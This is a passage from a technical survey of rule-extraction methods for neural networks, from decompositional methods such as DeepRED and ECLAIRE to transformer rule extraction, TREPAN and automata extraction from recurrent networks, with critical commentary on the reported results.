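Deleting contradictory rules along the way reduces these numbers, though often not by enough. Zilke and colleagues did 141 runs on five networks with different settings, and 65 failed. Of these, 54 ran out of their 10 gigabytes of memory, usually while merging, and the other 11 exceeded 24 hours. For a network that recognised the handwritten digit 1 from 784 pixels, only 4 of 21 runs finished, all 4 after unimportant inputs had been removed.

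DeepRED did best on eight-bit parity. Its rules, extracted using 150 of the 256 patterns, were right for all of the other 106. A decision tree trained on the same inputs and the network's answers did no better than chance. But the researchers had built this network by hand so that its layers combined the bits step by step and its hidden units had clear logical roles, and training may not produce such units. DeepRED also extracted 128 rules of eight conditions each, the minimum for any DNF of eight-bit parity, so the rules were hardly easier to read than a list of the patterns.

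On two artificial tasks with trained networks, DeepRED's best rules did better than the simple tree on the task where the true rule compared one input with another, and worse on the task where ordinary thresholds were enough.

### Adding rules instead of multiplying them

Much of the growth comes from substituting one condition at a time. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid it with a method called ECLAIRE, which substitutes whole rules:

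1. For each hidden layer separately, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
2. It treats all the conditions of such a rule together as a single yes-or-no question, and learns rules that answer this question directly from the inputs.
3. It pools the resulting rules from all the layers and lets them vote.

If one hidden-layer rule turns into four input rules and another turns into three, they produce seven rules in total. The running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data, and a computer can process the layers in parallel. But the rules no longer show how one layer builds on another, and a reader has to consider all the votes to understand an answer.

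The researchers compared ECLAIRE on six tasks with an updated version of DeepRED and a pedagogical baseline that learned rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. Each table cell shows fidelity, number of rules and running time on a 2016 laptop.

| Task (hidden layers) | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant inputs (3) | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 s | 91.4%; 87; 4 s | 53%; 1; 0.2 s |
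| Breast cancer, receptor type (2) | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 s | 94.7%; 48; 61 s | 93%; 22; 21 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type (2) | 89.3%; 599; 523 s | 89.4%; 30; 54 s | 89.3%; 13; 17 s |
| MAGIC, gamma rays (3) | 81.0%; 5,143; 708 s | 87.4%; 396; 58 s | 85.4%; 58; 3 s |
| MiniBooNE, neutrinos (5) | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 s | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 s | 94.1%; 151; 87 s |
| Letters of the alphabet (2) | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 s | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 s | 60.3%; 468; 5 s |

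ECLAIRE is clearly the better of the two decompositional methods. DeepRED's rule counts also varied enormously between repetitions, averaging 9,150 for XOR with a standard deviation of about 16,000. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, which magnifies every small difference between two trees.

It is less clear whether looking inside the network is worthwhile. The XOR task is the best case for it. Neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the answer on its own, so a tree that splits on one input at a time has no useful split to make. The network's hidden layers have already combined the two inputs. On the four cancer and physics tasks, however, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two percentage points higher than the baseline's, and it produced two to ten times as many rules.

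On the letters, ECLAIRE did worse than the baseline, but both did poorly because of the program they used to build trees. With CART instead, ECLAIRE reached 85.3% with 3,706 rules, and the baseline reached 85.2% with 1,094. When ECLAIRE could also use the raw inputs as another hidden layer, it reached 88.8% with about 4,800 rules.

All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on the test data.

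### Some layers are easier to describe than others

ECLAIRE's pooled rules don't reveal which layers are hard to put into rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured this directly by searching for the best M-of-N rule for each unit. They gave every rule R a loss,

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

where E is the share of test inputs on which the rule disagrees with the unit, and C measures the rule's length when written as a DNF, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A larger β favours shorter rules.

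The search sorts the unit's inputs by the size of their weights. It then tries every value of M for the first input, the first two, the first three and so on, which takes about n² tests for n inputs instead of an exponential number. The search finds the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can take all combinations of values, but may miss that rule if the inputs are correlated.

One unit in the paper's example covers a small patch of a clothing image. With little penalty on rule length, the best rule had the form "5 of 13", which expands to 6,435 conditions in DNF. A moderate penalty changed it to "3 of 4", or 12 conditions, and a heavy one left a single condition. The paper gives the three errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its other results suggest that these are fractions rather than percentages, which would make the error rates about 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%.

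Inner layers were usually harder to describe with rules than the final layer. In a small network that rates cars, rules of modest length matched the first hidden layer 90.3% of the time and the second 98.4%. In two of three networks for handwritten digits, the layer just before the last was the hardest to describe. In the third, whose lower layers had first learned to reconstruct the images, no rule of any length described the final layer accurately.

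The high scores for final layers also need a baseline. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so a rule that never fires is right about 90% of the time for any one digit. The short rules reached 98.7%, which is a real improvement, but a smaller one than it looks without the baseline.

The activation function also affected rule length. Tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, allowed much shorter rules than ReLU units for a similar error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect this is because a tanh unit has fewer inputs with small effects. This suggests changing a network to make it easier to describe with rules, and González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain deep networks for this purpose in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*.

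### How errors accumulate

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested each layer's rules on the network's true activations. In a complete set of rules, every layer above the first instead receives its values from the rules below, including their mistakes.

Suppose a network has six layers and the rules for each layer agree with that layer on 95% of inputs. If the errors are independent and each one changes the final answer, the combined rules agree with the network on 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of inputs. To keep 95% agreement overall, the rules for each layer would need to agree with it on more than 99.1% of inputs. Even that may be hard to reach, because a layer has many units. If 20 units each have a rule that is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 rules are right together only 82% of the time.

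The true figure for six layers could be somewhat lower or much higher than 74%. It would be 70% if every layer failed on different inputs, and 95% if all six failed on the same difficult inputs. An error also does no harm if the next rule doesn't use the unit where it occurs.

DeepRED is vulnerable to this problem because it trains each tree on true activations but then feeds it the outputs of other trees. ECLAIRE makes only two approximations however deep the network is, one from a hidden layer to the answer and one from the inputs to the hidden-layer rule. On the five tasks with two classes, its lead over DeepRED grew with depth. The lead was 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points on the two tasks whose networks had two hidden layers, 3.3 and 6.4 on the two with three, and 8.2 on the one with five.

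Accumulating errors could explain this pattern, but so could the much coarser trees that DeepRED had to use to finish in time on the larger datasets. On the gamma-ray data, DeepRED could not split any group of fewer than 700 examples, while ECLAIRE could split groups of 50.

Validity interval analysis doesn't accumulate errors in this way. Its intervals loosen with every layer, so it proves fewer rules about deep networks, but the rules it does prove are exact.

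### Two recent ways round substitution

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) builds trees from the top down, much as DeepRED does, but leaves out the merging. The rules for each layer stay separate and form a logic program that a standard solver can run. In the earlier example, where three substitutions led to almost 4.8 million rules, the separate layers would need only 259 (1 + 6 + 36 + 216), even if no two conditions were the same.

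Keeping the layers also shows what the hidden units do. In a small network that computes the XOR of two bits, one unit in the last hidden layer has activations of −0.44 and −0.37 when the bits match, and −0.23 and 0.52 when they differ. A single threshold on this unit gives the answer, so the layer's other unit is unnecessary. Trieu and Son suggest using such findings to make networks smaller. But the program then contains conditions such as "unit 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.37", which refer to the unnamed units that substitution was meant to remove.

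Gamal El-Din and colleagues avoid the deeper layers instead. They train a new network, often a smaller one that imitates the original, with activation functions whose curves divide naturally into sections. Each condition in their rules requires the weighted sum entering one first-layer unit to fall within a certain section. This sum depends only on the inputs, so the rules don't need to be substituted back through hidden layers. A small decision tree handles the inputs that no rule covers.

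On the gamma-ray data, one version of this method produced 44 rules with an average of 1.9 conditions and was right 84.4% of the time. ECLAIRE produced 396 rules with an average of 3.8 conditions and was right 84.6% of the time. The new rules agreed with their network on 91.8% of inputs, and ECLAIRE's agreed with theirs on 87.4%. The paper gives 89.4% for ECLAIRE, but that figure is from one of the breast cancer tasks. Because the two methods were applied to different networks, the agreement percentages don't show which method would describe the same network better.

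Conditions in the shorter list are harder for a physicist to check, because each combines up to three measurements in a weighted sum, whereas a condition in ECLAIRE's rules compares one measurement with a threshold. The approach also works best when the inputs are already meaningful to people. Gamal El-Din and colleagues put their activation functions into a small transformer too, but note that rules about its internal vectors would mean little to a person, because even the first layer of a transformer block receives a distributed code.

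## Extracting rules from pretrained transformers

The networks in DeepRED and ECLAIRE combine activations using weights that stay the same for every input. A transformer also has links whose strength depends on the input text, because its attention layers multiply pairs of activations to compute how much each token draws on the others. MofN, validity interval analysis and similar methods assume that one factor in each product is a fixed weight.

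### What attention adds

An attention layer contains several heads. Each head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can draw on. The score s of a pair is the dot product of the query and the key, up to a constant factor. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

and then adds up a third set of vectors, the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

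Queries and keys both come from the running vector, which carries distributed codes. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) rewrites this vector as a sum of features found by a sparse autoencoder. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. With 24,576 features, there are about 604 million possible pairs. The attention weights must also add up to 1, so any new word reduces the weight on the others, and a rule about two words can fail because of a third.

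The running vector also makes substitution harder. A head in layer 9 may use something that layer 2 wrote, so rules for layer 9 can't refer only to layer 8.

### Rules over chosen neurons

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoid most of these problems by leaving the lower layers out of the rules. Their method picks one layer and works as follows:

1. For each neuron and each class, it finds the activation threshold that best separates that class from the others. The measure is purity, the share of the class at or above the threshold plus the share of other examples below it. If a neuron is on for 90% of sad tweets and off for 80% of the rest, its purity for sadness is 1.7. A useless neuron scores about 1 and a perfect one 2.
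2. It keeps the purest neurons for each class, 15 in the main experiment. "This neuron is above its threshold" becomes a condition, which the researchers call a hidden predicate.
3. It records which predicates hold for each training example of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes an AND, and an OR joins them into a DNF.
4. It trains a decision tree to shorten the result, which leaves about five conditions per AND.
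5. It "grounds" the predicates in the input. For text, it masks one word at a time and notes which words switch a predicate off, and roughly where in the sentence they stand.

On the gamma-ray data, six such rules agreed with a small network on 90.8% of inputs, while ECLAIRE needed almost 400 rules for slightly lower agreement. The harder test was DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. The model itself was 80.59% accurate.

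| Layer the rules refer to | Accuracy of the rules | Number of ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The rules for layer 1 are no better than always predicting "anger", which would score 39.3%. The rules for layer 6 score 80.58%, and the gap between this and the network's accuracy amounts to less than one tweet in the test set of 1,421. But two classifiers with this accuracy could disagree on almost 39% of tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones. Geng and colleagues do not report fidelity for the transformer.

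The layer-6 result is also less surprising given that the "neurons" are entries of the running vector at a special token from which the classifier reads its answer. By the last layer, the five purest entries for joy all score above 1.82, so each one alone is nearly enough to tell whether the tweet is joyful. The rules describe how to read off an answer that the network has already computed.

Grounding is meant to connect the rules to words. For sadness, the top words in layers 1 and 2 are mostly words like "the", "i" and "of". In layer 6 they are words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". Four of the first six entries for layer 6 are "sad" in different positions, which suggests that position hardly matters. The words found this way identified sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, a general dictionary of emotional words. EmoLex is a weak baseline because it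 was not fitted to these tweets.

Masking one word at a time can also miss words that support each other. If a tweet contains both "sad" and "lonely", the predicate may stay on when only one is masked. Masking "sad" switched off one layer-6 neuron in 25 of 31 cases. Masking the words listed for the purest joy neuron, "laughter" and "hilarious", switched it off only three times in total.

### Exceptions and counts

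Friedman and colleagues studied the attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and looked for the pairs of input features that activate each output feature. They describe each pair with two scores. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier token. The value score measures how much the earlier feature then raises or lowers the output feature.

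The simplest extracted rule is a skip-gram rule, such as "if 'If' came earlier and the current token is 'then', the feature is on". An absence rule adds an exception. For example, one first-layer feature fires at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" appears too. The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly and suppresses it mainly by drawing attention away from "://".

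Suppose that "com" gives "://" a score of 2 and "twitter" a score of 3, and that no other tokens matter. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://" and the output is 0.119. With "twitter", "://" gets e² / (e² + e³), or 27%, of the attention, and the output falls to 0.27 × 0.119 − 0.73 × 0.007 = 0.027. If "://" occurred three times, the output would rise to 0.059. This competition for attention can therefore produce a counting rule, which depends on how often a token appears. The researchers found a few of these, including a feature that tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times.

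To avoid testing 604 million pairs, they took the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores for each output feature, then the 100 best current-token features for each of those. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs and joined the best ones with OR. About 100 pairs were enough to predict most output features well, though predictions were worse in higher layers.

Possible exceptions were common. The article puts the share of first-layer features with at least one at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, and the share grows in higher layers. The count is generous because any of the 24,576 features qualifies as an exception if it attracts more attention than the main feature and has a negative value score, however small. Even so, adding a word that triggers the exception to the start of a text lowered the output on average, and each extra copy lowered it further.

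Friedman and colleagues' accuracy test would mostly miss such exceptions. It compares the texts that activate a feature most with random texts that do not activate it at all. Random texts rarely contain web addresses, let alone Twitter ones, so a rule without the exception would score almost as well as one with it. They acknowledge that the test makes it easy for rules to be too broad.

The rules are also easiest to read in the first layer, where each input feature can be matched to particular tokens. In higher layers, the rules' conditions are learned features that someone has to interpret.

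### Programs in place of heads

A program can describe an attention head's whole pattern without listing pairs of features. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that take only the text and return attention weights. For each head, they then chose the program from the whole collection that best matched its real weights. The average overlap with the real weights was 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in the larger Llama-3B. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program had been written for a different head.

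Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. The baseline for this figure is the effect of deleting the heads. In a third model, TinyLlama, deletion did no more harm than the programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. In the other two models, programs did less harm than deletion at every level, which is better evidence that they capture something the model uses. However, a program describes only where a head directs its attention, and the vectors the head passes on remain as hard to interpret as before.

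*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes how to extract simple programs from small transformers, each trained on one artificial task. Whether this would work for language models, which learn many tasks at once, is an open question.

### Turning every block into logic

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, replace a whole network, including attention. They worked with DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, and the first six blocks of BERT, a model that uses context from both directions. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP. They first trained both networks to classify short texts, including the emotion tweets that Geng and colleagues used, and then converted them.

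In the resulting circuit, each token has one of 64 states between blocks, instead of a vector of 768 numbers. The token that the final answer depends on, called the readout token, has 16 states of its own. Every token also carries one of 257 fixed codes, which depends only on the word piece. A block then works in four steps:

1. For each head, small tables turn the current token's state into one of 16 query codes, and the other token's state and word code into one of 16 key codes each. The score of a pair is a sum of whole numbers looked up in tables, the largest with 16 × 16 = 256 entries. This replaces the multiplication of two activations.
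2. The head selects some tokens and ignores the rest. In one version, order selection, it keeps every token whose score is within 3 of the highest. In the other, rule selection, a learned yes-or-no rule replaces the scores.
3. The block checks, for every state and code, whether at least one or at least two of the selected tokens have it.
4. Rules over these conditions give each token its next state.

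After the last block, each condition that holds for the readout token adds whole-number votes for the classes. The final step is therefore a weighted sum, even in the version with rule selection, where every earlier step is a rule or a table.

The rules stay short partly because many combinations of conditions never occur. Suppose a rule depends on A, B and C, and A and B always occur together in the training data. Only four of the eight rows of the truth table then appear. If the right output is 1 only when all three conditions hold, "A and C" is enough, because the rows in which A and B differ are "don't-care" entries that may take any value. But if a new text contains A and C without B, the rule outputs 1 even if the original network would not have. The small tables match their entries exactly, while the rules for the next state may also make some errors on the training data.

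Li and colleagues convert the last block first and work down to the input. They start with the states needed to separate the classes, then work out which states each block below must supply. They can merge two states if the distinction between them makes almost no difference to the circuit above. They fit each block to the original network's activations. After converting all six blocks, they refit the rules to the states that the circuit itself produces, which DeepRED did not do. This lets later rules adapt to the mistakes of earlier ones.

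### What the error bound guarantees

The researchers also prove a limit on how errors build up. Let εₘ be the share of texts on which block m, given the right states, produces a wrong state that matters to the next block. With six blocks numbered from 0 and a final vote whose error is ε₆,

share of wrong answers ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε₆

If no step fails, every block receives the right states and the answer is right. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one step to fail, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing. If seven steps each fail on 3% of texts, at most 21% of the answers are wrong.

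Li and colleagues describe the errors as adding "rather than compounding", which makes the result sound better than it is, because the total error in any chain of this kind is at most the sum of the individual errors. The benefit of working from the output down is that a block can have any error that doesn't affect the next one.

The requirement is still strict, because one wrong token counts as a failure. If each of 30 tokens independently gets the right state 99% of the time, a step fails on 26% of texts. The failure rates of seven such steps add up to more than 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues do not report measured values for the separate errors, so it is unknown how much the bound guarantees for their circuits.

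### Accuracy and agreement

A useful baseline is a bag of words, which adds up a weight for each word piece in the text and ignores the order of the pieces. Li and colleagues fitted one to the predictions of the original network (the teacher) on the same training tweets, so this is a simple form of pedagogical extraction. The table shows accuracy on the emotion task, followed by agreement with the teacher in brackets. The circuit figures are averages of five runs.

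| | DistilGPT2 | BERT, six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Circuit, order selection | 67.7% (71.0%) | 71.1% (75.2%) |
| Circuit, rule selection | 56.4% (58.2%) | 61.8% (63.3%) |
| Bag of words | 64.0% (65.3%) | 63.8% (68.7%) |

Order selection does better than the bag of words on both measures, so the circuit captures something about the network that word weights don't. Rule selection would be easier to read, but it does worse than the bag of words on both.

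On four other tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, order selection averaged 70.6% for DistilGPT2 and 70.9% for BERT, about two points above the bag of words. But on two of the four it scored about 67%, less than always choosing the more common answer would. That baseline scores about 69% on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 68% on MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). The clearest gains over simple baselines are therefore on the emotion task and on QQP (judging whether two questions are duplicates).

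The conversion can also be partial, keeping the teacher's lower blocks and placing the circuit above them. With order selection, average agreement with the teacher across all five tasks then falls as follows.

| Blocks converted | DistilGPT2 | BERT, six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| 6 | 73.7% | 76.1% |

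With one block converted, DistilGPT2 was about as accurate as before (78.9% against 78.8%) but gave a different answer on 7.4% of texts. As with NEUROLOGIC, rules for the top of the network perform well, but their conditions depend on lower layers that nobody has converted into rules. Extending the rules down to the words greatly reduces their agreement with the network.

Agreement also fell on unfamiliar text, where the don't-care entries do nothing to preserve it. On tweets from other tasks, the order-selection circuits agreed with their teachers 62.3% of the time for DistilGPT2 and 62.7% for BERT. The bags of words agreed only 42.8% and 47.3% of the time, respectively.

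### Leaving out the teacher's mistakes

Li and colleagues fitted their circuits only to training examples that the teacher classified correctly. For DistilGPT2, this removed the 6.9% of emotion tweets on which the teacher was wrong. In a single run of each version, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.3% with order selection and from 52.4% to 54.8% with rule selection. A small circuit can make only a few distinctions, and removing these examples keeps it from using any of them to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

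However, agreement with the teacher fell slightly, from 72.0% to 71.0% and from 56.9% to 56.4%. On tweets from other tasks, it fell from 64.6% to 62.3% with order selection. On the remaining training examples, the teacher's answer is the correct label, so the circuit's final answers are fitted to the truth on a selected set of tweets, though its internal states still come from the teacher. Selecting examples this way helps someone who wants an accurate classifier, but it removes the examples that would show why the teacher fails.

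The fitted rules can also be unstable. BERT misclassified only ten of its 3,257 training tweets, but leaving those ten out changed the accuracy of its rule-selection circuit by 5.4 points. Changing the random seed has a similar effect, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and circuits that differ this much cannot all describe the same network well.

### What a shared state means

Li and colleagues show how to read one decision, for the tweet "So exhausted I could cry" followed by a crying emoji. The DistilGPT2 circuit correctly answers "sadness", 495 votes ahead of joy. Of the 61 conditions that hold, the three strongest provide 263 votes of this lead:

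| Condition: a selected token has | Token in this tweet | Other words that share it | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word code | exhausted | feel, feeling, alone | +75 | −19 |
| Another word code | cry | bad, lack | +37 | −50 |
| A certain state | exhausted | heart, miss, lost | +79 | −3 |

A word code is defined exactly by the list of word pieces that share it, which anyone can print. But DistilGPT2 has about 50,000 word pieces, so an average code covers almost 200. The method also groups words by how much attention they receive and which class they suggest, so a group need not correspond to a concept. For example, "feel" and "exhausted" share a code. When the head selects "feel" in "I feel wonderful", the first condition therefore adds the same 75 votes for sadness as it would for "exhausted", and other conditions have to outweigh them.

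States are harder to interpret than codes because, after the first block, they can depend on the surrounding words. "Heart", "miss" and "lost" are examples of tokens that can have the state, and they help a reader guess its meaning, as example texts do for a neuron. To know exactly when a token gets that state, a reader has to follow the rules back through the earlier blocks. In one DistilGPT2 circuit, these rules contain 1,436 conditions, but the tables that define their codes and scores take another 227,000 when written as logic.

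The example also makes little use of attention. All three conditions use the same head, which selects every token in this short tweet, so the two conditions about word codes only check whether the tweet contains a word from a certain list. A bag-of-words model with a separate weight for "feel" could do the same.

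## Learning rules from the network's answers alone

Pedagogical extraction uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Li and colleagues, for example, fitted a bag-of-words model to their teacher models' predictions. The method therefore applies whether a network's codes are local or distributed, and even to models that aren't neural networks. The rules refer only to inputs, so they are readable only if the inputs already mean something to people.

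### How TREPAN grows a tree

Ordinary decision-tree programs run short of data as they work. Each question divides the training examples, so the questions near the bottom of the tree depend on very few of them. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that this need not happen when the tree is supposed to describe a network, because the network can label as many new inputs as anyone wants. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

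1. The network labels its own training examples. These labels replace the original ones, because the tree should copy the network's mistakes too.
2. If too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates extra inputs and the network labels them. Each extra input has to satisfy all the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to that node.
3. TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N condition. For example, "2 of {A, B}" can become "2 of {A, B, C}" or "3 of {A, B, C}".
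4. It next expands the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04, so it comes before one with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 70%, which scores 0.03.
5. A leaf becomes final when the network has given the same answer to enough inputs there. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size the user has chosen.

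*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the number of identical answers that step 5 requires as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on how sure the user wants to be. For 95% confidence that at most 5% of inputs are exceptions, z is 1.645 and step 5 requires 52 identical answers.

TREPAN generates an input by picking each feature's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. If the path includes an M-of-N test, TREPAN first picks enough of the N conditions at random to satisfy the test and makes them true. A feature cannot appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies both could be a hard satisfiability problem.

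### A split the training data leave undecided

Suppose a tree for the driving network first tests for pedestrians, and four training scenes without a pedestrian reach the next node. Two have both a red light and brake lights ahead, and the network answers "stop". The other two have neither, and it answers "go". Testing for a red light separates these scenes as well as testing for brake lights, so a program with only this data would have to choose between the two tests arbitrarily.

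Each feature is present in half of the scenes. TREPAN samples the two separately, so its extra scenes also include combinations that the training data lack:

| Red light | Brake lights ahead | Training scenes | Extra scenes | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Stop |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Go |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Go |

"Red light?" still separates the eight scenes perfectly into stops and gos, so its information gain is 1 bit. "Brake lights ahead?" now produces one group with three stops and one go, and another with one stop and three gos, for a gain of 0.19 bits. TREPAN therefore splits on "Red light?".

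This is the right choice for describing the network, but it relies on scenes that may never occur. If red lights and brake lights always appeared together in training, the network didn't learn to distinguish them, and its answers to the last two rows depend on the weights it happened to end up with.

### TREPAN's results

Craven tested TREPAN on six classification tasks and compared its trees with those C4.5 learned from the original labels. The table gives accuracy and fidelity on test examples.

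| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Conditions, TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
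| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 29.7 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on four. But Craven chose these tasks because networks did better than trees on them, so the advantage may not carry over to other data. On word stress, a tree program that also used M-of-N conditions was more accurate than TREPAN, at 85.3%.

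Craven judged the extracted trees to be generally as comprehensible as C4.5's. This is hard to accept for the promoter task, where TREPAN's tree had about 12 questions but 15 times as many conditions as C4.5's. Craven also does not report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks, a comparison the fidelity figures need. On the protein-coding task, the network was wrong on 5.9% of examples and C4.5's tree on 9.6%, so they must have agreed on at least 84.5%, even though C4.5 never used the network.

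Craven also extracted a tree from a network that controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The tree had only four questions but matched the network's decisions 89% to 92% of the time, even under traffic patterns missing from the tree's training data. Most disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so either decision would have been about as good.

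### What the queries decide

A tree of limited size can't describe a network equally well everywhere, so its fidelity, or how closely it matches the network, depends on which inputs TREPAN generates. When Craven drew feature values evenly from their whole range, regardless of how common they were, fidelity on realistic test data fell considerably on three of the six tasks. Using no extra inputs also lowered fidelity on three tasks, but on the telephone-fault task it raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. Many features of a telephone line depend on each other, and sampling them separately had produced lines that could not exist, so part of the tree described the network's answers for these impossible lines.

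Unrealistic queries are still useful for finding odd behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks on machine-learning models, warns that a copy can agree closely with a model on natural test data and still miss branches that those data never reach.

Realistic queries are much harder to generate for images and text than for tables. Choosing each pixel separately produces something like television static, and choosing each word by its frequency produces a jumble. The network will classify both, but its answers reveal little about how it classifies photographs or sentences. One solution is to collect real, unlabelled examples, such as the many DNA sequences that Craven mentions. Another is to train a second network to generate queries, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes in its review of attacks that copy models. For networks that process text, *On Computability,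 Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) argues that successful extraction needs a language model to guide the queries. All of these methods can make the queries more realistic, but a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would still be unreadable.

### Rule sets that evolve to match a network

NeuroRule (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary search instead of growing a tree step by step as TREPAN does. It is unrelated to the 1995 NeuroRule of Lu and colleagues, which clustered hidden activations. The new system keeps a population of 100 rule sets and recombines and mutates them over 200 generations, favouring those that give the network's answer on the most inputs. Every rule that matches an input votes on the answer, and a default rule covers inputs that no rule matches.

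The researchers tested it on small networks trained on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. They split each dataset in three different ways, each time separating patients with extreme measurements from ordinary patients. They used the ordinary patients for training and testing, and the others only for testing. On average across the nine splits, rules evolved to match the network were more accurate than rules evolved from the original labels, by 0.6 percentage points on ordinary patients and 1.5 points on patients with extreme measurements.

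These figures measure how often the rules were right about the patients. The paper's results do not include how often the rules agreed with the network. In one setting, the rules were correct for 90.9% of the extreme breast-cancer patients and the network was correct for 75.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of these patients. Kodavanti and colleagues take such results as a sign that the rules capture general principles. They may be right, but the disagreement also means that the rules are a poor guide to what the network does with unusual patients.

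When the search also rewarded short rule sets, their average size fell from 39–197 conditions to 1.5–14, with little change in accuracy. Rules evolved from the original labels shrank similarly, and learning from the network no longer gave an advantage. This supports a doubt that Al Iqbal (2011) raises about TREPAN in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*. TREPAN ends by training a tree, which could be trained on the original data instead. For someone who only wants accurate rules, training a network first is worthwhile only if it improves the rules, as it did on Craven's tasks. Someone who wants to understand the network still has to extract the rules from it.

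Kodavanti and colleagues also tried the method without the original data, drawing each feature at random between its lowest and highest value. Accuracy on ordinary patients fell by 3.8 points on average. They suggest that the rules reproduced the network's mistakes in regions where its training data included few patients.

### Automata from recurrent networks

If-then rules refer to a fixed list of inputs, but a recurrent network reads sequences of any length. It reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector of hidden activations after each. A deterministic finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but each symbol moves it to one of a finite set of states. The state it ends in determines whether it accepts the sequence. An automaton needs only two states to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. In DNF, the number of ANDs needed for the same check doubles with every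 extra digit.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) recovers such automata with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network and, if not, returns a string that only one of them accepts.

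Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. Membership queries show that it accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states. The network also rejects "10" and accepts "11", which fits a two-state automaton where 0 keeps the current state and 1 switches to the other. L* then proposes this automaton. If it were wrong, a counterexample would reveal two strings that lead to the same state but should lead to different ones, and L* would add a state.

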